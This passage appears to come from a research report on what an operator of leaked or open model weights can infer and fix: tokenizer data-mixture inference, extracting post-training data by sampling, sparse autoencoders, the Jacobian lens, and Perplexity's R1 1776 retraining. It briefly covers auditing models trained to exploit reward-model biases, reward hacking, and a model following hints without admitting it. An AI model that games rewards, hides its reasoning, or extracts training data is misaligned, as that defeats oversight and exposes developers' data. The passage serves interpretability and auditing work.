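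In the researchers' own test, GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0 percent of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7 percent of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary lacks these tokens, explained 72.2 percent of the same phrases. The shared vocabulary is therefore a likely cause of the fault, and an outsider can establish this without seeing any training data.

The researcher who ran the translation test also looked for the source of the phrases. Phrases that the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they appear in spam and in lists of words to block. The rank correlation between search hits and correct answers was 0.448. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI used text from GitHub. The evidence would be stronger if GitHub hits predicted the answers better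 than hits on the web as a whole.

GPT-5's weights are not public, but it has the same basic vocabulary as gpt-oss. The researcher used gpt-oss's embeddings to choose which of about 200,000 tokens to try on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language, that apparently means "people". Findings from one model can thus help an investigator study another with the same tokenizer, although a shared tokenizer is a much weaker connection than shared weights.

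### What the order of merges reveals

A tokenizer can provide evidence without any weights. Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a collection of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats these two steps, finding and merging, many thousands of times. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order.

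*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) uses a tokenizer's merge order to estimate what was in its training text. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. No other pair was more common at that point, which suggests that the text included a lot of code.

Suppose a tokenizer was built from English and Spanish. The invented counts below show how often three pairs occur in 1,000 characters of each language.

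| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 1 |
| d + e | 5 | 25 |
| i + n | 20 | 8 |

Let α be the share of English. If the first merge is "th", that pair must have been at least as common as "de" in the whole mixture:

30α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 25(1 − α)

This is true only if α is at least 49 percent. If the second merge is "de", that pair must have been at least as common as "in":

5α + 25(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 8(1 − α)

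This requires α to be no more than 53 percent, so two merges narrow the share of English to between 49 and 53 percent. A real tokenizer has far more merges, and each merged pair had to be more frequent than every other pair available at the time.

An outsider has to count pairs in sample text rather than the developer's text, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. The program therefore finds the mixture that violates them least. Hayase and colleagues tested it on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. The table converts their average scores into typical errors, in percentage points.

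| What was mixed | Number of categories | Typical error | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | 10 | 0.015 | 12 |
| Programming languages | 10 | 0.07 | 12 |
| Web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers | 5 | 1.3 | 20 |

These results assume that the sample text closely resembles the developer's. When the researchers built tokenizers from web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points. The error in a real case is probably closer to this, and the estimates are still accurate enough to be useful.

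The method estimated that 39 percent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2 percent for GPT-3.5's. OpenAI built the gpt-oss tokenizer by adding chat-format markers to GPT-4o's, so the 39 percent estimate applies to it too.

The tokenizer doesn't necessarily reflect the text that gpt-oss trained on. For its first Llama model, Meta reported that 82 percent of the training data came from two collections of web pages and 4.5 percent from books. From the tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues estimated 11.3 percent web text and 23.1 percent books, and they suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from different text. Llama 3 is a clearer case, because Meta copied its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer. An investigator who didn't notice the copying would attribute OpenAI's data to Meta.

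Token order can also help estimate how common a single phrase was. Zhang and colleagues had experts label every Chinese token longer than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The experts classed 773 (46.6 percent) as polluted, more than half of them related to online gambling. Byte-pair encoding usually adds common tokens before rare ones, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency. The team measured this relationship on public collections and tested it on mC4, where they estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14 percent.

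For GPT-4o, the team picked the name of a Japanese adult film actress, which has its own token. They estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese text, and that her name appeared 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". To check this, they mixed such pages into the Pile, a public collection of text, at 0.5 percent and built a new tokenizer. The name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's tokenizer. The result makes the estimate plausible, but the Pile is mostly English, so 0.5 percent of it is not the same as 0.5 percent of OpenAI's Chinese text. The team acknowledges that only OpenAI could confirm the figure.

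### Word clusters in the output layer

The weights might show what the model itself, rather than its tokenizer, was trained on. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applies singular value decomposition to the output layer, the matrix that scores every possible next token, and lists the tokens that score highest along each of the strongest directions. In gpt-oss-120b, these are software terms for some directions, capitalized words from technical specifications for others, and Chinese characters for others. These results agree with OpenAI's brief description of the training data but add little to it.

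More surprisingly, the most coherent group in Google's Gemma 2 2B consists of fragments of pre-19th-century English printed with the old long s. The study concludes that digitized historical documents were a substantial part of Google's data and strongly shaped this layer. But Land and Bartolo found that the output vectors of rarely used tokens tend to point the same way because training pushes them all in the same direction. The group's tightness could therefore mean instead that Gemma saw very little old printing. Checking whether Gemma can repeat these tokens would help decide between the two explanations.

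### Choosing public documents by their gradients

With a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, an investigator can look for documents that would have produced the same change. Jack Morris, who later tried to rebuild the base of gpt-oss-20b, worked on such a method with colleagues at Cornell. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* describes how it searches a large public collection. For each document x, the program calculates u(x), the change that one training step on x would make to the weights. It then looks for a set of documents whose combined changes point from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones:

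Σ u(x) ∝ W_ft − W_ref

The program adds documents one at a time, taking into account what it has already chosen, because the documents that score best individually tend to be alike and combine poorly. Suppose the weights moved by (2, 0), and three documents would change them by (1, 1), (1, 0.9) and (1, −1). The first two are nearly the same and together give (2, 1.9), while the first and third give exactly (2, 0). To save computing time, the program uses only the gradients of the last layer. For classification tasks, where each document needs a label, the fine-tuned model supplies one.

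To test the method, the researchers chose 1,000 documents from a pool of 10,000 and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The first three rows of the table give the accuracy of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. The last row gives the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Task | Random documents | Selected documents | Real training data |
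|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Predicting web text (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The selected documents were a useful substitute for the original training data, especially for the news task, but in the Llama test they resembled it no more closely than random documents did, by either of the study's two measures of similarity. An investigator who read them to find the origin of a fault might therefore blame a kind of text that the developer never used. The method is more promising when some of the real data is public, because its results improved as the researchers put more of the true training documents into the pool. It may therefore be able to locate leaked data.

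The method needs the base model, which OpenAI has not released for gpt-oss, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it there. The tests also used fine-tuning on only 10,000 short texts, whereas post-training a frontier model uses much more data of many kinds.

### Getting a model to write out its post-training data

Sampling needs no second model. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted a post-trained model with only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model tends to continue with the kind of question it saw there, followed by an answer. AuditBench's investigators used a similar method to learn about planted behaviors.

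The team drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared each with the 939,000 public examples from its supervised fine-tuning. They found almost no copies when they counted matching characters. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed the incorrect answer choices, and the two texts scored only 0.70 out of 1 for matching characters. The team then used a second model to compare meanings, and the same pair scored 0.99. Using a threshold of 0.95 for meaning, they estimate that character matching misses at least nine in ten of the examples a model can reproduce.

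Even loosely related texts score high, so these scores should be treated with caution. Samples that began with only the general marker for a new text averaged 0.857, compared with 0.892 when the user marker was added. The near-exact matches are much better evidence than the averages. Some examples were also far easier to extract than others, particularly when similar ones had appeared earlier in training or many times, so a rare example that caused an unusual fault might never be extracted.

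The method also works after reinforcement learning, which is more surprising because that training doesn't directly teach a model to reproduce its training questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model based on Qwen2.5, reproduced some of these questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after reinforcement learning.

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the samples were useful as training data. They collected about 930,000 of them, cleaned them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on the result. The fine-tuned model scored within five points of one trained on the original data on seven of eight benchmarks. It scored 16 points lower on the eighth, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. When they repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, the two datasets produced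 similar scores on mathematics tests.

An operator with only the weights could do all the sampling and, unlike in the contamination test on Qwen2.5, wouldn't need to suspect a particular document first. But the researchers could tell copies from inventions only because the training data was public. An operator with a stolen model would have many plausible questions and answers but couldn't be sure which the developer had used.

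### Rewards, the order of stages and discarded runs

None of these studies recovers a reward signal. Sampling can reproduce the problems used in reinforcement learning, and if they are math questions with a single right answer, it is reasonable to guess that a program checked the answers. Open-ended requests reveal much less about how answers were scored. OpenAI's goblins, for example, could have come from a judge that favored playful answers or one that favored creature words, and the sampled requests might look the same in either case.

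The order of training stages affects the weights, but to infer it, an investigator would need to know what trace each order leaves. The guess that coding came last in gpt-oss rests on a high norm, which has several possible causes. Comparing a model with its published base can show that a feature predates the base's release, but it doesn't settle the order of the later stages. For example, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* found groups of offensive words in both the base and assistant versions of a small Qwen model, so the groups must have formed before Alibaba released the base.

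An investigator probably can't learn about discarded training runs from the weights. If a developer tries four learning rates and keeps one model, the other three runs don't affect the final weights. Those weights might contain some trace of the learning rate the developer chose, but not of the comparison that led to the choice. Models made by averaging several runs, as the Olmo 3 team did at one stage, are an exception because each run contributes to the result.

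## Gemma Scope: what it takes to build interpretability tools from scratch

An operator who cannot learn how a model was trained can still study what it computes when it misbehaves. Anyone who runs the weights can record the activations, but these are long lists of numbers, and researchers need tools to interpret them. One of the most expensive is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which the operator of a stolen model would have to build. Google DeepMind's account of building SAEs for its open-weight Gemma models is the best guide to the cost.

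### How to build a sparse autoencoder

An SAE rests on the assumption that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and that many of these directions stand for something a person can name. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector from the model. The first line turns it into f, a much longer list of feature strengths, and the function σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants.

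Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of nonzero features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.5, the second term is 1.0 with two features and 0.5 with one, so training favors the single feature.

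To get training examples, the builder runs the model on billions of tokens of text and records x at one place in one layer. Each SAE covers only the place it was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in most layers, each with about 16,000 to a million features.

The features come without names, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to label them. A language model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that do not, and writes an explanation. It then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and must pick out those that activate the feature. It tended to score slightly better on features that were active less often. Not every public feature has a label. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the page for feature 978 of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 SAE showed only a button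 to generate an explanation.

A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, which is not the same as what it does. To test its effect, an investigator changes the feature's strength while the model runs:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, fᵢ is its current strength, and c is the strength the investigator wants. Setting c to zero removes the feature. In Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 1024 by 2 and strengthened a feature labeled "Division". At some strengths, this changed the operation in the problem, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's arithmetic.

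### Why an SAE fits only one model

Training starts from random weights, so nothing determines in advance which direction will represent a concept. Suppose someone rotated every activation in the example above by 90 degrees and adjusted the weights applied to the activations to compensate. The model would produce the same text, but (3, 4) would have become (−4, 3). A feature that measures the direction (0.6, 0.8) would now get 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0 instead of 5. Two models trained separately differ by much more than a rotation, and often their vectors don't have the same number of entries. Vectors in gpt-oss have 2,880 entries, while those in Qwen3.5-27B have 5,120.

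An SAE can, however, work on a close relative of the model it was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base version. This worsened the model's predictions only slightly more than using an SAE trained on the chat version did. McDougall and colleagues used this to save work by taking finished SAEs for the base models and training them a little further for the chat models.

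An operator who has found a public model related to a stolen one could do the same, but should not rely on the borrowed SAE to find a fault. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly makes old features stronger or weaker, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A fault from post-training could well be among the new ones. The borrowed SAE would then have no feature for it, and this gap would barely lower the average quality of its reconstructions.

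### What Google DeepMind spent

The main release of Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most come in several versions that differ in how many features are active at once, which brings the total to over 2,000. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20 percent as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and it saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk.

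Training a single SAE took fairly little compute. With 131,000 features, eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about 24 hours. The compute added up because Gemma Scope repeated this for every layer, place and setting.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers the entire Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer. SAEs reconstruct an activation, while transcoders imitate the computation in a layer's feed-forward part. For selected groups of layers, it also includes crosscoders, which here connect layers of one model rather than compare two models. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company's figures of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion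 trained parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* does not report the total compute used.

For a larger model, an operator can work out the storage in advance. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. If the operator records one vector per token for 4 billion tokens, at two bytes per number, each layer needs:

4,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 65.5 TB

Storing the activations from all 80 layers would take about 5.2 petabytes. The model's weights are about 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the activations from one layer would fill roughly 470 times as much space as the weights.

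The operator can avoid nearly all of this storage by computing activations on the fly. The model processes text, the SAE trains on the activations, and the program discards them. The program only needs to hold enough activations to shuffle them, so that the SAE doesn't train on one document at a time. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled about a million at once. Storing that many would take 16 gigabytes for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

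Discarding the activations means computing them again for every new attempt. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so running 4 billion tokens through 70 billion parameters takes about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations. At a plausible rate of 400 trillion operations a second, one Nvidia H200 would need about 390 hours, half the GPU time Morris used to rebuild a base model for gpt-oss-20b. One run can supply several SAEs if there is enough memory to train them side by side. But Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They recommend computing activations on the fly if disk space is limited or if the builder already knows the right settings, but someone building a first SAE for an unfamiliar model seldom knows them.

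Google also had text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data, which it used to train the base SAEs. An outsider doesn't have this text. The choice of text matters, because the first Gemma Scope SAEs did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, and Lieberum and colleagues attributed this to the mostly English training text. An outsider can partly make up for the missing data by having the model generate text. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took users' questions from two public datasets and trained on the models' responses. An operator with only the weights could do the same.

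### What others have built for larger models

Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes a much smaller project than Gemma Scope, an SAE for one layer of a model with 9 billion parameters. Collecting the activations and training the SAE took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. But it was trained on only 50 million tokens, while the smallest SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on 80 times as many.

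Full sets of SAEs exist for small models. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat models, but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one. It describes complete sets for large models as still highly resource-intensive. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba provides SAEs for every layer of seven of its own models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Neuronpedia lists a set by Andy Arditi for gpt-oss.

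Above that size, outsiders have mostly settled for training SAEs on one layer. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents the SAE for the 70B model. According to Goodfire's download page, it reads layer 50 and has about 121 active features per token. For the full DeepSeek-R1, Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning and another on mathematics. It also published the passages that most strongly activated each feature, because few independent researchers can run a model that large.

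The largest published attempt concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of the model for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive rate, this would have taken nearly a year. The engineers modified SGLang, a program for serving large models quickly, to copy activations out of the GPUs without holding up the model. They also had the model read existing text instead of writing new text, since it can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. A group of eight GPUs then processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups needed about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

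Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used its features to redirect the model's reasoning during a coding task. The engineers do not mention releasing this SAE, and Goodfire's list of public models does not include it.

| Model | Parameters | Who built the SAEs | Layers covered | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Its developer | All | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Its developer | All 40 | Yes |
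| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Goodfire | 1 of 80 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Goodfire | 1 of 61 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1 trillion | Goodfire | 1 of 61 | None listed |

No public SAE seems to exist for the largest mixture-of-experts models of 2026, but the Kimi project suggests that size alone would not stop a well-funded thief from training one. Collecting the activations took fewer GPU-hours than Morris's experiment on a model one-fiftieth the size, though it required engineers who could rewrite part of an inference server. The project collected activations from only one layer, which may be the wrong one. Saving them from all 61 layers would take about 2 petabytes if the others compress equally well.

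### Cheaper tools

Several tools need no such project. The logit lens, which AuditBench's agents also had, applies the model's own final step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

words = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the output matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula needs nothing beyond the model's weights, so an operator can use it on the first day. But it treats h as if it were in the final layer's coordinates, and the words it produces for early layers are usually meaningless.

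A probe is a small classifier that reads activations:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The investigator collects activations from examples with and without some property, and fits the vector w and the number b so that p is near 1 when the property is present. The investigator can use similar examples to make a steering vector, such as AuditBench's honesty vector. Both tools take minutes to compute once the examples exist, so they are convenient for a fault the operator can already trigger, but the investigator can't use them to find a fault nobody has thought of.

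Tools that take less work to build are not always weaker. AxBench, a benchmark on Neuronpedia's list of releases, states in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering. But in AuditBench, agents did worse with honesty steering than with ordinary chat.

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes how to train a language model to accept those activations as part of its input. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines questions and answers about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in which the oracle reads activations from web text and predicts the words before or after them. An operator with only the model's weights could also build an oracle, because running the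 model generates the activations needed for training. The oracle should also work on fine-tuned versions of the model, even though it has never seen their activations.

An oracle's answers are hard to trust, however. *Building Better Activation Oracles* lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems, and there is no good way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. If a user has asked for medical advice, for example, an oracle's report that the model is thinking about medicine may add nothing to what the transcript already shows. Proposed remedies include better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers at once. Oracles did help AuditBench's agents with one model, though slightly less than prompting tools did.

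### Has anyone reproduced the Jacobian lens?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a tool that costs far less than an SAE and reads more than the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It corrects for the change of coordinates between layers with a matrix J:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

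words = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The derivative describes how a small change to h would alter the final layer's activations at the current token and later ones. Gurnee et al. averaged it over 1,000 prompts so that J captures what an activation generally makes the model likely to output, rather than its role in one particular text. If J left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

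In a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model may already retrieve "basketball" when it reads "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens can miss it there because it is designed to find the next word. The J-lens is more likely to show it because it counts effects on later tokens.

Most of the original experiments used Anthropic's closed models, but others have reproduced some of them on open-weight models. Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, to review the paper and gave him an early draft. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he reports that he and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, because Anthropic's tests had shown that ten work almost as well as 1,000. They also tried four prompts on a Qwen model with 397 billion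 parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200s. The results looked reasonable, though Nanda says they did not check them thoroughly.

The results did not agree completely. Gurnee et al. found that in the middle layers, swapping an intermediate idea changed the model's output more than swapping the answer itself. For example, in a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, France is the intermediate idea and Paris is the answer. On some prompts in the Qwen model, the two swaps were about equally effective. This difference matters for the theory that the model stores intermediate steps of reasoning, but less for an operator who only wants to read the words.

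Within days of publication, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, made the tool available on Neuronpedia for 12 open models, including gpt-oss. They also offered ready-made matrices for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. When they asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens ranked "spiders" first, although the question never names the animal. A separate release, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, provides matrices for eight models, with a companion set for DeepSeek.

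For a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers, J takes 134 megabytes per layer at two bytes per number, or under 11 gigabytes for 80 layers. The operator needs only some ordinary text, rather than the developer's pretraining data, and enough memory to compute derivatives through the model. Nanda expects that to be the main difficulty with models too large for one machine.

The J-lens can name a concept only if the concept has its own token, so what it can name depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team noticed that phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. In an English vocabulary, a similar idea might need several tokens, and the J-lens would then miss it. Nanda expects an SAE to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

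Audits have produced some encouraging results. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, Gurnee et al. saw the words "reward" and "bias" in the lens. Nanda was impressed, but warned that such training can make a model represent its planted subject all the time. Anthropic's auditing agent did somewhat better with the lens than with SAEs in some settings, but much worse at detecting reward hacking and unexpected switches of language.

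### Nothing to check the labels against

An operator can buy computing power, but it is harder to find out whether a tool's answers are true. With only the weights, the operator can measure an SAE's reconstruction error and insert the reconstructions into the model to see how much its predictions worsen. But accurate reconstructions don't guarantee meaningful features. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of quality, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this a year later.

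Automatic labels also do not establish that features reflect what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns against trusting high scores, because a network with random weights has learned nothing to explain. Such a network could still score well because its activations depend on which word it is reading. A feature that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to label but is not evidence of learned behavior.

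The number of features adds to the problem. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, and an investigator looks for those that are unusually active when the model gives faulty answers. If the threshold lets through 1 percent of unrelated features, about 655 will pass by chance, and some of those will probably have suggestive labels. The investigator can discard most of them by testing them again on new examples and then changing their strengths to see whether the model's answers change.

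Interventions can also give misleading results. Goodfire found that strengthening features at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had no useful effect. Strengthening them worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", which R1 seems to treat as part of the prompt. Strengthening some features too much made R1 return to its original behavior before its text became incoherent. An operator who didn't know this could reject the right feature after intervening too early or too strongly.

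A developer has more evidence to check the results against. If a feature seems to cause a fault, the developer can check whether the feature grew stronger at the checkpoint where the fault appeared, or search the training data for examples that activate it. The developer can also test the tool on old faults whose causes are already established, as OpenAI could with the goblins. An operator with only the weights has to create test cases by planting known faults in copies of the model. These tests would identify a tool that doesn't work at all, but a good score on them would be a poor guide to how well the tool finds natural faults.

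A reader describes such a test in a comment under Nanda's review. The reader used a public J-lens to detect when a small Qwen model followed hints without admitting it, and had labels showing when this happened. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a program that only counted words in the transcript, and the gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. This is one informal test on one small model, but the reader needed the labels to find out how little the lens added.

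Nanda considers the J-lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The operator can still confirm some explanations by testing the model's behavior, which requires no training records. If the bookkeeping assistant seems to misread dates because of a feature for American documents, she can keep the date and the total fixed, change only the address, and see whether the feature and the error change together. But if her tools find no suspicious feature, she can't tell whether the model has no such fault or the tools can't detect it.

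## R1 1776: repairing behavior without the original training pipeline

An operator may be able to train away a fault without finding its cause. In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Perplexity had the public weights but not DeepSeek's training data or reward records. The retrained model handled most of these subjects better in English, but outside testers found much of the old behavior in its Chinese answers and some in a compressed copy of a smaller version.

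### How Perplexity retrained the model

Perplexity wanted R1 for its own products. eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as writing that it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a user who asks how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price, which a model can answer only if it will discuss Taiwan.

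According to the China Media Project (2025), Perplexity had experts analyze the model and used a dataset based on 300 topics that the Chinese state censors. *R1 1776*, an entry in the AI product directory There's AI For That, adds that Perplexity collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, along with valid reasoning for the answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, but the smaller R1 usually left its reasoning empty when it refused. Examples that supplied only a better final answer might therefore have taught the model to keep skipping this step.

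To test the result, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitized answer. The company also says on the model's download page, *R1 1776*, that the model matched the original in mathematics and reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* names four benchmarks in the comparison: MMLU for general knowledge, DROP for reading, and MATH-500 and AIME 2024 for mathematics.

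These checks leave large gaps. None of the four benchmarks tested whether the model still wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, as CrowdStrike later reported the original model did. Because the same company chose both the training topics and the test prompts, it could easily have overlooked the same subject in both.

### What remained in Chinese and after compression

The China Media Project tried the free version on Perplexity's service. In English, the model discussed most contentious topics with more nuance than before, but its Chinese answers "remained largely unaltered". When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still replied that the island had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

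One possible reason is that the training prompts included too little Chinese. Another is that the slogans and the refusals had different origins. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no Chinese state media, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. The researchers also found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, so this text has evidently reached Western developers' training data too. If R1 learned its slogans in pretraining and its refusals in post-training, training it to stop refusing might leave the slogans in place.

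Some of the behavior may also predate R1's reasoning training, since DeepSeek-V3 already censored about 13 percent of the *R1dacted* prompts. Perplexity could train on examples without knowing how much of the fault came from each training stage, but it couldn't tell which parts of the fault its examples had failed to fix.

Rager and colleagues ran their search for forbidden topics on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The released weights showed little sign of censorship, but a quantized copy produced refusals in line with Communist Party positions. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, in this case in eight bits. Perplexity had already tested the model with a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

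Rounding might explain the difference, though this is a guess. Suppose the repair moved a weight from 0.501 to 0.504, and the compressed format keeps only multiples of 0.01. Both values round to 0.50, so the change disappears. Other weights cross a rounding boundary, which makes their change larger than it was in the original repair. Across billions of weights, much of the repair should survive, but the errors could bring back a behavior that was only just suppressed. Whatever the cause, operators should test the copy they intend to run, since they often compress a large model to fit their hardware.

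### Five ways to repair a model

Training on new examples is one of five main repair methods. None of them needs the original training pipeline, but each has its own requirements.

| Method | What the operator needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Control of the system prompt | Works only while the instruction is present |
| Steering | A direction in the activations that controls the fault | Can make the text incoherent if too strong |
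| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of the right behavior | May fix only cases that resemble the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, and a program or model to score the answers | Expensive, and the scores may favor a new bad habit |
| Distillation from an earlier copy | A version from before the fault appeared | Most thieves would not have one |

A prompt instruction, such as the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 about goblins, takes minutes to write and is easy to remove. Steering is also reversible, because it does not change the weights.

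The other three methods change the weights. Of these, reinforcement learning requires the most judgment, because someone has to decide what a good answer is and express it as a score. OpenAI meant to reward a nerdy personality but also ended up rewarding mentions of goblins. An operator who builds a new reward to remove one habit can make a similar mistake, with fewer people and tests to catch it.

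### Restoring lost abilities from an earlier copy

Distillation doesn't require writing a reward, because an earlier model does the scoring. Thinking Machines tried this after its own training damaged a model. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it took Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that already followed instructions well, and trained it further on those documents.

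In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a model trained on documents learned their contents but became worse at following instructions. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data helped, but no mixture fully preserved that ability. Training with LoRA didn't preserve it either, and the model learned less from the documents.

The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher for the damaged version, the student:

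1. The student answers prompts from Tulu 3's public training data, which have nothing to do with the company's documents.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token the student wrote.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The reward for each token x is:

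reward = ln p_teacher(x) − ln p_student(x)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.006, the reward is ln(0.01), or about −4.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. Maximizing this reward minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence described for Morris's rebuilt model, with the student's probabilities as p and the teacher's as q.

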